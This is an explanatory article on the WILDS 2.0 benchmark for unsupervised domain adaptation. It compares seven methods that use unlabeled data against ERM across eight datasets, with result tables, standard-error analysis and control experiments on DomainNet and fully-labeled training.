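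Masked language modeling is the method for text. The algorithm picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a comment or review. It replaces 80% of those with a blank, replaces another 10% with a random token and leaves the rest as they are. The network then predicts the original token at each chosen position. The loss is the average over the set $M$ of these positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \text{altered text})$$

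where $w_i$ is the original token at position $i$. Filling the blanks in "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK" takes both grammar and knowledge of the world. The researchers pretrained for 1,000 steps with 8,192 texts per step. That amounts to about five passes over the unlabeled comments and about 30 over the much smaller set of unlabeled reviews.

### Which methods ran on which datasets

The seven methods and eight datasets make 56 possible combinations, and Sagawa and colleagues ran 35 of them.

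| Dataset | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV | Masked language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Camelyon17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| FMoW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| PovertyMap | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| GlobalWheat | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
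| CivilComments | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |

Most of the gaps in the comparison come from augmentation. FixMatch and SwAV depend on it, so the researchers ran them only on the four datasets for which they had defined augmentations. FixMatch without augmentation would be almost the same as Pseudo-Label, since the weak and strong copies of each example would be identical. The researchers ran Noisy Student without augmentation on the wheat photographs and the molecules.

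The reasons for not using augmentation differ by dataset. The researchers omitted it for wheat photographs for simplicity, because shifting an image would also require moving the boxes around the wheat heads. That reason doesn't apply to brightness changes, which leave the boxes in place. For molecules, the researchers judged that augmentation techniques were not well developed. Methods for augmenting text existed but were less standard than those for images.

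CORAL and DANN are hard to adapt to object detection, so the comparison leaves them out for the wheat photographs. It also leaves them out for CivilComments, where the labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution.

Two exclusions are harder to understand. The researchers left Pseudo-Label out of PovertyMap because its hard labels do not suit a task where the model predicts a number. Yet they ran FixMatch and Noisy Student there, and because they define confidence only for classification, it is unclear how FixMatch's confidence threshold applied to a wealth index. They also left Noisy Student out of both text datasets without giving a reason, although they ran it without augmentation elsewhere.

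As a result, 23 of the 35 combinations are on the four datasets with augmentation. Only 12 cover text, molecules and object detection, and none of those datasets has results for more than four of the seven methods.

### Networks, tuning and computing budget

WILDS 2.0 used the same type of network for each dataset as WILDS 1.0: standard image networks for the photographs, tissue images and satellite images, an object detector for the wheat, a graph network for the molecules, and the compact language model DistilBERT for the text. The networks for iWildCam, FMoW and GlobalWheat started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and DistilBERT was also pretrained. The network for Camelyon17 had no ImageNet pretraining, so comparing SwAV with ERM on the tumor images means comparing a pretrained network with one that had no pretraining.

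For each method and dataset, the researchers drew ten combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update) at random from fixed ranges and trained a model with each. They picked the combination that performed best on the labeled OOD validation set, such as the images from the fourth hospital, and used the same set to decide when to stop training. They then repeated the training with the chosen settings 3 to 10 times, depending on the dataset, and reported the average and standard deviation. They did not use the ID validation data.

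| Method | Settings drawn at random |
|---|---|
| ERM | Learning rate |
| CORAL | Learning rate, share of unlabeled data, penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 |
| DANN | Learning rates, share of unlabeled data, penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 |
| Pseudo-Label, FixMatch | Learning rate, share of unlabeled data, threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Noisy Student | Learning rate, share of unlabeled data |
| SwAV, masked language modeling | Learning rate for the supervised stage only |

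Each batch contained 3, 7 or 15 unlabeled examples for every labeled one. The learning rate could be up to ten times higher or lower than a central value, which the researchers derived from the WILDS 1.0 setting for most datasets. According to the WILDS release notes, the default settings in the public code differ from those used in these experiments, so reproducing the scores requires the separate record of exact settings.

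Methods that train on both labeled and unlabeled data got roughly twice as much computation as ERM, measured in batches. They still made fewer passes over the labeled data, because unlabeled examples filled most of each batch. On FMoW, ERM made 60 passes over the labeled images, while these methods made 30 with 3 unlabeled images per labeled one and 8 with 15. On Amazon, rounding to whole passes increased the number of batches further. With 15 unlabeled examples per labeled one, a single pass took more than five times as many batches as ERM's three passes.

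The methods also handled batch normalization differently. This step, used in many networks, rescales signals by the statistics of the current batch. In CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label, labeled and unlabeled examples shared those statistics. In FixMatch, labeled images shared them with the strongly augmented unlabeled images, while the weakly augmented copies had their own. Noisy Student processed labeled and unlabeled data separately. Any difference in score between FixMatch and Noisy Student could therefore come partly from batch normalization, as well as from the threshold or how often the labels change.

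The whole study took more than 600 runs and 7,000 hours on V100 graphics processors, an average of less than 12 hours per run.

### Objections to the tuning

Sagawa and colleagues describe the tuning as careful but acknowledge that methods using unlabeled data have more hyperparameters than supervised training, and that these can change OOD performance considerably. Every method got ten random draws of hyperparameters, although ERM had one setting to tune and DANN had at least three. If a quarter of the possible combinations work well, ten draws miss them all about 6% of the time. If only a tenth do, ten draws miss them all about 35% of the time. A poor score for DANN could therefore reflect unlucky settings more easily than a poor score for ERM.

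The validation domains differ from both the source and the target domains, so tuning on them doesn't leak information about the test data, but it may fail to pick the best model for the target. Earlier results had suggested this problem, since models that did about equally well at the tuning hospital varied widely at the test hospital.

Much earlier research on adaptation avoided this problem by tuning on labeled target data, which a real user would not have. Sagawa and colleagues did the same when they checked their implementations on DomainNet, to be consistent with that work, and they note that it overestimates performance. The WILDS rules are stricter and more realistic, so part of the difference between a method's success on DomainNet and its results on WILDS could come from how researchers selected the models rather than from the kind of shift.

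The rules are still generous in assuming labels from at least one shifted domain, which a hospital or conservation group might not have. The researchers suggest that better selection methods could use the unlabeled target data, or labeled and unlabeled validation data together. Six of the eight datasets have unlabeled validation data, but the study did not use this data for selection.

### Other choices that may have affected the scores

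CORAL and DANN date from 2016. Sagawa and colleagues chose them because they are well established, and acknowledge that newer domain-invariant methods can do better. The WILDS release notes list one of these, adaptive feature norm, among the algorithms in the code, but the paper reports no results for it. Another newer method the researchers name, maximum classifier discrepancy, had scored below the baseline in the AdaMatch experiments with networks trained from scratch. The poor results of CORAL and DANN are good evidence about those two methods but weaker evidence about domain-invariant training in general.

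The researchers also ignored domain labels during training. Their versions of CORAL and DANN distinguish only labeled from unlabeled data, so the three training hospitals count as a single source. The researchers followed the original form of CORAL for simplicity and left the use of domain labels to later work. Domain labels were available even for the unlabeled data. Each unlabeled wildlife photograph, for example, comes with a record of which camera took it. Methods for several sources or targets already existed, and the researchers considered them promising for WILDS.

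Again for simplicity, the comparison used only one type of unlabeled data per dataset. On the tumor task, this left out 1.8 million unlabeled images from the training hospitals. The original FixMatch experiments used labeled and unlabeled images from the same distribution, and those images would have come closer to that setting than images from the test hospital. Unlabeled target data address the shift more directly, but a model's early labels for them are more likely to be wrong.

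SwAV and masked language modeling ran with mostly default pretraining settings because tuning them would have taken too much computation. SwAV took about three days on four processors per dataset, or 288 processor-hours. Ten trials on each of its four datasets would have taken more than 11,000 processor-hours, well above the total for the whole study. The default settings came from other data, so poor settings are a possible cause wherever SwAV fails to beat ERM, and tuning might have widened its lead where it succeeds. The same applies to masked language modeling, which ran for 1,000 steps at a single learning rate on both text datasets.

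## The main results, dataset by dataset

Of the 35 combinations of method and dataset that Sagawa and colleagues ran, 30 scored below ERM on the shifted test data. The five exceptions were Noisy Student and SwAV on both the tumor and land-use images, and Pseudo-Label on the online comments, where it led by only 0.3 points. The table gives every OOD score, with the standard deviation across replicates in brackets. Scores above ERM's are in bold.

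| Dataset and metric | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV | Masked language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) | – |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | **86.7 (1.7)** | **91.4 (2.0)** | – |
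| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | **37.8 (0.6)** | **36.3 (1.0)** | – |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |
| GlobalWheat, detection accuracy | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) | – | – |
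| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – | **66.9 (2.6)** | – | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) |

(All scores are percentages except those for PovertyMap. A dash means that the researchers did not run the method on that dataset.)

The April 2022 revision of the preprint and the version Sagawa and colleagues published at ICLR 2022 give the same scores. On the first four datasets, the ERM scores come from models trained with strong augmentation.

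### Standard deviations and standard errors

A standard deviation describes how far single runs tend to fall from their average. ERM averaged 82.0% on Camelyon17 with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so a hospital that trained one such model could easily end up with 75% or 89%. The average itself is less uncertain, because good and bad luck in individual runs partly cancel out. Its uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation *s* divided by the square root of the number of replicates *n*:

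$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the difference between two methods A and B, the errors combine as follows:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than two standard errors could well be chance.

For each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues ran as many replicates as WILDS 1.0 did. *Laplace Redux* (2021), a paper on estimating neural network uncertainty, used the models that came with WILDS 1.0 and lists ten replicates for Camelyon17, five each for PovertyMap and CivilComments, and three each for FMoW and Amazon. The calculations below use those numbers and assume three replicates for the other three datasets. PovertyMap's replicates correspond to the five ways of dividing the countries, so its standard deviation also includes real differences between countries.

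The next table sorts the 35 comparisons with ERM by this rule.

| Method | Datasets | Above ERM by more than 2 SE | Within 2 SE of ERM | Below ERM by more than 2 SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DANN | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FixMatch | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy Student | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| SwAV | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Masked language modeling | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
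| All | 35 | 2 | 18 | 15 |

Only SwAV on Camelyon17 and Noisy Student on FMoW were more than two standard errors above ERM. Noisy Student on Camelyon17 fell just short, at 1.96 standard errors. About half of the comparisons were too close to tell which method was better, so the 30 lower scores can't all be counted as harm. But 15 differences were clearly negative, far more than chance would produce if the methods were as good as ERM.

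The rule is lenient for datasets with three replicates, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A stricter test would move some of the 15 negative results into the middle column, including Pseudo-Label on the wheat photographs and SwAV on the wildlife photographs. It would also make Noisy Student's gain on FMoW borderline.

The standard errors also leave out variation from the hyperparameter search, because all replicates of a method used the same chosen settings. This variation can matter as much as the random seed. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that minor changes to the training hyperparameters improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. A gain of a point or two over ERM on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the unlabeled data helped.

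### Tumor images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 had both the largest gains and the largest losses in percentage points. The table lists ID accuracy at the three training hospitals next to OOD accuracy at the fifth hospital, which also supplied the unlabeled images.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Standard error of OOD | OOD difference from ERM (its standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
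| ERM | 90.6 | 82.0 | 2.3 | – |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 2.1 | −4.1 (3.1) |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 | 2.9 | −13.6 (3.7) |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 2.6 | −14.3 (3.5) |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 1.5 | −11.0 (2.8) |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 0.5 | +4.7 (2.4) |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 0.6 | +9.4 (2.4) |

For example, SwAV's standard error is 2.0/√10 = 0.63, and ERM's is 7.4/√10 = 2.34. The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 2.34²) = 2.42, so the 9.4-point difference is almost four times its standard error.

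On Camelyon17, SwAV's accuracy at the fifth hospital was less than a point below its ID accuracy, and higher than ERM's accuracy at its own training hospitals. Part of this gain could come from pretraining itself, because the Camelyon17 network was not pretrained on ImageNet. The PovertyMap network wasn't either, and SwAV did not help there, so pretraining on just any images from the task does not seem to be enough. Pretraining SwAV on the 1.8 million unlabeled images from the training hospitals and comparing the result would have tested this directly.

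Noisy Student's average gain was smaller and less certain, but its accuracy varied much less between runs. An ERM run one standard deviation below average would score about 75%, compared with about 85% for Noisy Student. This difference would matter to a hospital that trains only one model. SwAV reduced the variation by a similar amount.

The results for Pseudo-Label and FixMatch are stranger. Both were slightly more accurate than ERM at the training hospitals, but at the fifth hospital Pseudo-Label was 14 points less accurate than ERM and FixMatch was 11 points less accurate. This happened even though the fifth hospital was the only one whose unlabeled images they had used. Both methods had learned the labeled task well, so the failure was not visible in their ID scores.

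*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that ID accuracy on Camelyon17 is a poor guide to accuracy at the fifth hospital. Among many kinds of image model trained with different random seeds, those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at that hospital. One possible reason is that the test images come from only ten slides. Images cut from the same slide resemble one another, so tens of thousands of them may amount to far fewer independent examples.

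The researchers tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by building datasets from many altered copies of a few originals. Reducing the number of distinct test images increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than reducing the number of distinct training images. This simulation on other data makes the explanation plausible for the tumor images but doesn't prove it.

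### Satellite images from later years

The next table gives the same figures for FMoW. The standard errors assume three replicates.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Standard error of OOD | OOD difference from ERM (its standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.6 | 34.8 | 0.9 | – |
| CORAL | 58.9 | 34.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 (0.9) |
| DANN | 57.9 | 34.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 (1.3) |
| Pseudo-Label | 60.9 | 33.7 | 0.1 | −1.1 (0.9) |
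| FixMatch | 58.6 | 32.1 | 1.2 | −2.7 (1.4) |
| Noisy Student | 61.3 | 37.8 | 0.3 | +3.0 (0.9) |
| SwAV | 61.8 | 36.3 | 0.6 | +1.5 (1.0) |

ERM's ID score is much higher here than the 48.6% in the WILDS 1.0 results, most likely because ID performance is defined differently. Sagawa and colleagues measured it on held-out images from the training years, not on the OOD test images.

On FMoW, Noisy Student's gain of 3.0 points is about three times its standard error. SwAV's gain of 1.5 points is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Sagawa and colleagues say both methods consistently improved OOD performance on FMoW and the tumor images. That is true of the averages, but the evidence for SwAV is much weaker on FMoW than on the tumor images. Four methods scored below ERM, but none was clearly worse.

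Noisy Student gave the best result, but it recovered only about 12% of the 25.8 points that ERM lost between the ID and OOD tests. Some of that gain may have come from the familiar sites among the unlabeled images.

### Pseudo-labels that change and pseudo-labels that stay fixed

Noisy Student and FixMatch both combine pseudo-labels with consistency regularization, but Noisy Student beat FixMatch on all four datasets where Sagawa and colleagues ran both, including by 15.7 points on Camelyon17. The poor scores especially surprised them because FixMatch had done very well in their check on DomainNet.

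The researchers explain this by when the pseudo-labels are made. FixMatch starts making them while the model is still poor, whereas Noisy Student takes them from a fully trained teacher. The researchers suggest that constantly updating the pseudo-labels might hurt generalization, as the original Noisy Student paper also suggested. A model that trains on its own wrong label could become more likely to repeat the mistake in the next batch.

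The comparison with Pseudo-Label, which also refreshes its labels in every batch, supports the same conclusion. Noisy Student beat it on all five datasets where both were tested. Neither method used augmentation on the wheat and molecule datasets, so differences in augmentation cannot explain Noisy Student's lead on those two.

Still, this explanation is a conjecture, because Sagawa and colleagues did not run FixMatch with fixed labels or Noisy Student with changing ones. The methods also differ in their use of dropout and of a confidence threshold.

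Batch normalization is another possible explanation. The four methods that normalized labeled and unlabeled images together all scored below ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, while Noisy Student and SwAV, which kept them separate, scored above it. These results don't show how much of the pattern comes from the labels and how much from the normalization. Neither explanation is complete, since FixMatch used the same changing labels and the same normalization on DomainNet and succeeded.

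### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

None of the six methods beat ERM on iWildCam, even though there were four times as many unlabeled photographs as labeled ones. Noisy Student, DANN and FixMatch came within 1.2 points of ERM's macro F1 of 32.2, which is well within the noise. CORAL scored 4.3 points below ERM, and its ID score was 40.5, compared with ERM's 47.0. The other methods had ID scores between 46.3 and 48.5, so they did about as well as ERM on cameras seen in training.

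Sagawa and colleagues found this surprising because researchers had first demonstrated several of these methods in semi-supervised learning. They suggest that the unlabeled photographs, which come from other cameras, may differ too much from the labeled ones, whereas both kinds of data came from one distribution in the original FixMatch experiments. The original Noisy Student experiments used labeled images from ImageNet and unlabeled ones from JFT, a much larger collection of photographs.

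The researchers did not test this explanation. Noisy Student had worked before even though its labeled and unlabeled data also came from separate collections, ImageNet and JFT.

Self-training may have struggled partly because 13% of the unlabeled photographs show unfamiliar species. This explains less convincingly why SwAV scored 3.2 points below ERM, since SwAV doesn't assign species labels to the unlabeled photographs. The photographs do contain useful information, because a control model trained with their true labels did far better than any of these methods.

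The tuning procedure may also have failed on this dataset. Irie and colleagues found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. The hyperparameter draw that did best on the validation cameras, out of a method's ten, may therefore have been far from the best for the test cameras. This was a smaller risk for ERM, which had a single setting. Irie and colleagues also found it crucial to tune separately for each metric, because the best settings for average accuracy need not be the best for macro F1.

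They also reported a strong correlation between certain cameras and certain species. A model can learn in training that a particular background usually comes with a particular animal, which is useless or misleading at a new camera. Unlabeled photographs from other cameras would not necessarily correct this, because a self-trained model would label them with the same mistaken associations.

### Wealth in new countries

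On PovertyMap, every method scored below ERM's correlation of 0.49, although they all had unlabeled images from the test countries. CORAL, DANN and FixMatch scored between 0.30 and 0.36. Noisy Student (0.42) and SwAV (0.45) were within about one standard error of ERM.

The three weakest methods also did worse than ERM in distribution, with ID correlations between 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 0.66 for ERM. On the tumor images, by contrast, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch maintained their ID accuracy and did poorly only on the target domain. On PovertyMap, the extra training objective seems to have interfered with learning the task, even for countries with labels.

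Unlike the other image datasets, PovertyMap requires the model to predict a number and uses images with seven channels. Sagawa and colleagues point out that researchers have studied both features relatively little. Predicting a number makes self-training difficult, because a predicted wealth index of 0.3 has no nearest class and comes with no measure of confidence.

SwAV helps test this explanation because it learns from the images without using the wealth index. The preprint notes that the change from classes to numbers should not affect SwAV, yet SwAV also underperformed ERM. The published version omits this remark. The shortfall of 0.04 is too small to establish that SwAV hurt performance, but its failure to help suggests that regression is not the only problem.

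The seven-channel images remain a possible cause. The augmentation changed color only in the three visible channels, so the network could learn to ignore visible color but received no similar training for the other four channels. Augmentation made no difference to ERM on this dataset, which fits the idea that these distortions do not match how satellite images vary between countries. The researchers did not test other distortions.

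### Wheat heads in new fields

Two methods were compared with ERM on GlobalWheat, where ERM scored 50.5%. Pseudo-Label scored 42.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and Noisy Student scored 49.3%. Noisy Student's 1.2-point shortfall has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the method may have been no worse than ERM.

In distribution, Noisy Student scored 78.8% and ERM 77.8%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 points, so the lead is probably real. Training on pseudo-labeled photographs from Mexico and the United States coincided with a small gain in the familiar European sessions and no gain in the new ones. However, the unlabeled photographs cover only nine of the 21 test sessions, so a gain in those nine could have disappeared in the average. Separate scores for the sessions with and without unlabeled data would have shown whether this happened.

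"Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation" attributes the limits of the wheat experiments mainly to the lack of augmentation. This does not explain Pseudo-Label's loss of 7.8 points, because the original method did not use augmentation.

Pseudo-labels can also go wrong in more ways in object detection. If a model misses a wheat head, the pseudo-labels contain no box there, and training on them trains the model to treat that spot as background. In a crowded field, this could happen many times in one photograph. Sagawa and colleagues did not examine the pseudo-labels for wheat.

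### Molecules with new structures

The clearest failures were on OGB-MolPCBA. Pseudo-Label reached an average precision of 19.7% and DANN 20.4%, compared with 28.3% for ERM. CORAL scored 1.7 points below ERM and Noisy Student 0.8 points below. The standard deviations for all methods except DANN were 0.1 or 0.2 points, so even Noisy Student's loss is many times its standard error. The dataset has no separate ID test set, so these scores don't show whether the methods also did worse on familiar structures.

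Sagawa and colleagues again point to the lack of augmentation. Flipping a photograph doesn't change which animal it shows, but removing an atom from a molecule can change its biological activity. This is a good reason to expect little from self-training on molecules, but a poor explanation for DANN's loss of 7.9 points, since DANN's original form required no augmentation.

Label imbalance may have contributed to Pseudo-Label's drop in performance, because one outcome of the biological tests is much more common than the other. A model with a confidence threshold would tend to keep mostly its predictions of the common outcome, so the pseudo-labels could be even more imbalanced than the real ones. Noisy Student has no threshold, which would fit its much smaller drop. This explanation is also untested.

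A difference in training may also have contributed to the losses. Methods that trained on labeled and unlabeled data together updated the network once every four batches, while ERM updated it after every batch. They processed twice as many batches as ERM, so they made about half as many updates. On most datasets, the researchers raised the learning rate in proportion to the data per update, but on the molecules they used a smaller increase because the full one made training unstable. Noisy Student trained under the same conditions and lost only 0.8 points, so this difference is unlikely to explain most of the losses of DANN and Pseudo-Label.

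### Comments and reviews

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 66.9% for Pseudo-Label and 65.7% for masked language modeling. With five replicates, Pseudo-Label's 0.3-point lead over ERM has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is no evidence of an improvement.

ERM itself had improved by about 10 points since WILDS 1.0, when its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. That is much more than any method gained from the 1.55 million unlabeled comments. The most likely reason is that Sagawa and colleagues now put equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in each labeled batch, which required no new data. Group DRO, which uses the demographic labels, had already reached 70.0% in the first study. For this kind of shift, knowing which comments belong to neglected groups seems to have helped more than having additional comments.

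On Amazon, all four methods scored below ERM's 54.2%, but by at most 1.9 points. CORAL and DANN both scored 53.3% with a standard deviation of 0.0, probably because of the metric, which is the accuracy of the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The test set averages 75 reviews per reviewer, so one review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, and 53.3% corresponds to 40 correct reviews out of 75. Three runs would give ERM's average of 54.2% and standard deviation of 0.8 if the reviewer at the 10th percentile had 41, 41 and 40 correct reviews. The gap between ERM and the two domain-invariant methods is then equivalent to one review in two of the three runs.

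On Amazon, the ID score is average accuracy, which was between 71.6% and 72.0% for every method. No method changed the results much, either for typical reviewers or for those whose reviews the model classified least accurately.

The failure of masked language modeling was unexpected, because earlier research had found that it helps to continue pretraining a language model on text from its target field, such as biomedical or computer science papers. Sagawa and colleagues offer two explanations. First, BERT, the larger language model from which DistilBERT was derived, may have learned from text that is closer to online comments and product reviews than to scientific papers, leaving less to learn from further pretraining. Second, the earlier studies adapted models to a new subject area, while CivilComments and Amazon measure performance on the groups or reviewers a model serves worst.

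The second explanation has some support. A control model trained with the true labels of the "unlabeled" comments and reviews gained only a few points over ERM, so much of the difficulty would have remained even if a method had used the extra text perfectly. The explanation about BERT's training text is more doubtful, because BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, which have little in common with comments on news articles. The researchers could have tested it by measuring how well DistilBERT filled in hidden words in comments, reviews and scientific papers before any further pretraining. If it already did much better on the comments and reviews than on the papers, it would have had less to gain from them.

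## The control experiments in the same study

The low scores on WILDS could mean that the methods are unsuited to real shifts, but they could also come from mistakes in the code or from unlabeled data that held little any method could use. Sagawa and colleagues ran a control experiment for each of the last two possibilities. They also trained ERM without augmentation to measure how much of the improvement on images required no unlabeled data.

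### The same code on photographs and sketches

To check their code, the researchers ran the six image methods on DomainNet, where earlier studies had reported gains. They used only one of its 30 pairs of styles, with labeled photographs as the source and unlabeled sketches as the target. Earlier work often used this pair, and it suited a network pretrained on ImageNet, which also consists of photographs. They trained the methods on 120,906 labeled photographs and 48,212 unlabeled sketches, then tested them on 20,916 other sketches and, for the ID test, 52,041 held-out photographs. The table gives averages over three replicates, and its last column lists scores from earlier papers for the same pair.

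| Method | ID accuracy, photographs (%) | OOD accuracy, sketches (%) | OOD difference from ERM (its standard error) | Earlier published OOD score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.5 | 35.9 | – | – |
| CORAL | 79.1 | 33.6 | −2.3 (0.4) | – |
| DANN | 77.8 | 39.4 | +3.5 (0.5) | 40.0 |
| Pseudo-Label | 79.9 | 36.1 | +0.2 (0.3) | 40.6 |
| FixMatch | 80.8 | 50.2 | +14.3 (0.3) | 45.3 |
| Noisy Student | 82.0 | 39.7 | +3.8 (0.2) | 32.6 |
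| SwAV | 79.0 | 38.2 | +2.3 (0.3) | – |

Every method except CORAL beat ERM on average. Pseudo-Label's lead is smaller than its standard error, so the check clearly supports only DANN, FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV. All six methods were less accurate than ERM on photographs, by 0.5 to 4.7 points.

FixMatch gained 14.3 points with a fairly small amount of unlabeled data, about two sketches for every five labeled photographs. On the tumor images, it had about two unlabeled images from the test hospital for every labeled image, yet it scored 11 points below ERM. A shortage of unlabeled data therefore probably doesn't explain its failure there.

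The earlier scores for DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch come from Zhang and colleagues. In the new experiments, DANN scored almost the same and FixMatch scored 4.9 points higher. Strong augmentation of the labeled photographs explains 0.9 points of that gain, because FixMatch scored 49.3% with weak augmentation. Pseudo-Label scored 4.5 points lower, which Sagawa and colleagues think is due to differences in hyperparameter tuning. If they are right, tuning can change a score by more than DANN's or Noisy Student's lead over ERM.

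The earlier score for Noisy Student comes from Berthelot and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch. Sagawa and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and expected to do better for that reason. Berthelot and colleagues also tested a version of FixMatch that adjusts its pseudo-labels towards the class mix of the source. With photographs as the source and sketches as the target, it scored 33.4%, compared with 29.6% for the baseline and 32.6% for Noisy Student. FixMatch's large lead on DomainNet therefore depends on the setup. The strong augmentation Berthelot and colleagues used was also weaker, with Cutout but without RandAugment.

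Sagawa and colleagues found no earlier results for CORAL or SwAV on this pair. This matters less for SwAV, which beat ERM. CORAL scored below ERM, and without a published score for comparison, the check can't show whether its poor results on WILDS come from the method or from this version of it.

The check also covers only image classification, so it does not test masked language modeling or the versions of the methods that the researchers adapted to wheat detection, molecules and wealth prediction. In addition, SwAV trained for the full 400 passes on DomainNet but could stop early on WILDS.

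### Tuning with target labels

On WILDS, Sagawa and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on the validation domains, so no target labels influenced the choice. On DomainNet, they followed earlier research and chose hyperparameters by measuring accuracy against the true labels of the 48,212 training sketches. The methods trained on the same sketches without labels.

The experiments by Berthelot and colleagues give an idea of how much this can matter. With a pretrained network, using target labels to find the best stopping point would have improved AdaMatch by 7.4 points, but maximum classifier discrepancy by only 0.4.

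AdaMatch is an extension of FixMatch, so FixMatch may be similarly sensitive. If FixMatch lost 7.4 points and ERM lost nothing, FixMatch would still be about 7 points ahead of ERM on the sketches. DANN, Noisy Student and SwAV lead by only 2 to 4 points, so a much smaller effect could remove their leads. This comparison is rough because the AdaMatch figures are averages over all 30 pairs of styles.

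The DomainNet check makes a serious coding error unlikely for the four methods that clearly beat ERM. It does not show that the kind of shift made them fail on WILDS, because the tuning rule also changed. Tuning on a third style in DomainNet, such as paintings, and then testing on sketches could separate the two effects. So could tuning on labeled target data in WILDS to see whether FixMatch recovers, though this would break the benchmark's rules.

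### Training with the true labels

Sagawa and colleagues ran their second control, fully-labeled ERM, on the four datasets with hidden labels: iWildCam, FMoW, CivilComments and Amazon. It trains on the usual labeled examples plus the "unlabeled" ones with their true labels. This is equivalent to self-training with every pseudo-label correct, and the researchers treat the result as an informal upper bound for self-training. They did not train on the test examples, and they tuned the control by the usual rules, with ten draws of the learning rate.

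The difference between fully-labeled ERM and plain ERM is the headroom, the most that a self-training method could be expected to gain. The share of it that a method achieves is

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{ERM}}}{S_{\text{fully labeled}} - S_{\text{ERM}}}$$

where *S* is the OOD score. For Noisy Student on FMoW, this is (37.8 − 34.8)/(58.7 − 34.8) = 3.0/23.9, or about 13%.

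| Dataset and metric | ERM | Best method with unlabeled data | Fully-labeled ERM | Headroom | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 | 23.9 | 13% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 | 11.8 | None |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) | 56.4 | 2.2 | None |

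The 13% is uncertain, with a range of about 5% to 20% at two standard errors either side of Noisy Student's gain. Even 20% would leave most of the headroom unused. The 11% on CivilComments means very little because the 0.3-point lead behind it is well within the noise.

On FMoW, the true labels removed most of the accuracy loss from the shift. They raised accuracy by 4.8 points on images from the training years and by 23.9 points on images from later years, which reduced the gap between the two from 25.8 points to 6.7. On iWildCam, they improved results by 7.6 points at familiar cameras and 11.8 points at new ones, so some of the benefit there probably came from having more labeled photographs of each animal.

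These results show that the extra images could help with the task. They do not show that a method could get the same benefit without labels, since perfect pseudo-labels require a model that can already do the task on the new data. Noisy Student's first teacher was the ERM model, which was right on 34.8% of test images in its worst region. If it did equally badly on the unlabeled images from that region, about two-thirds of its pseudo-labels there were wrong. The actual share may be lower because some of those images show sites from the training set. Comparing the pseudo-labels with the hidden labels would measure it directly.

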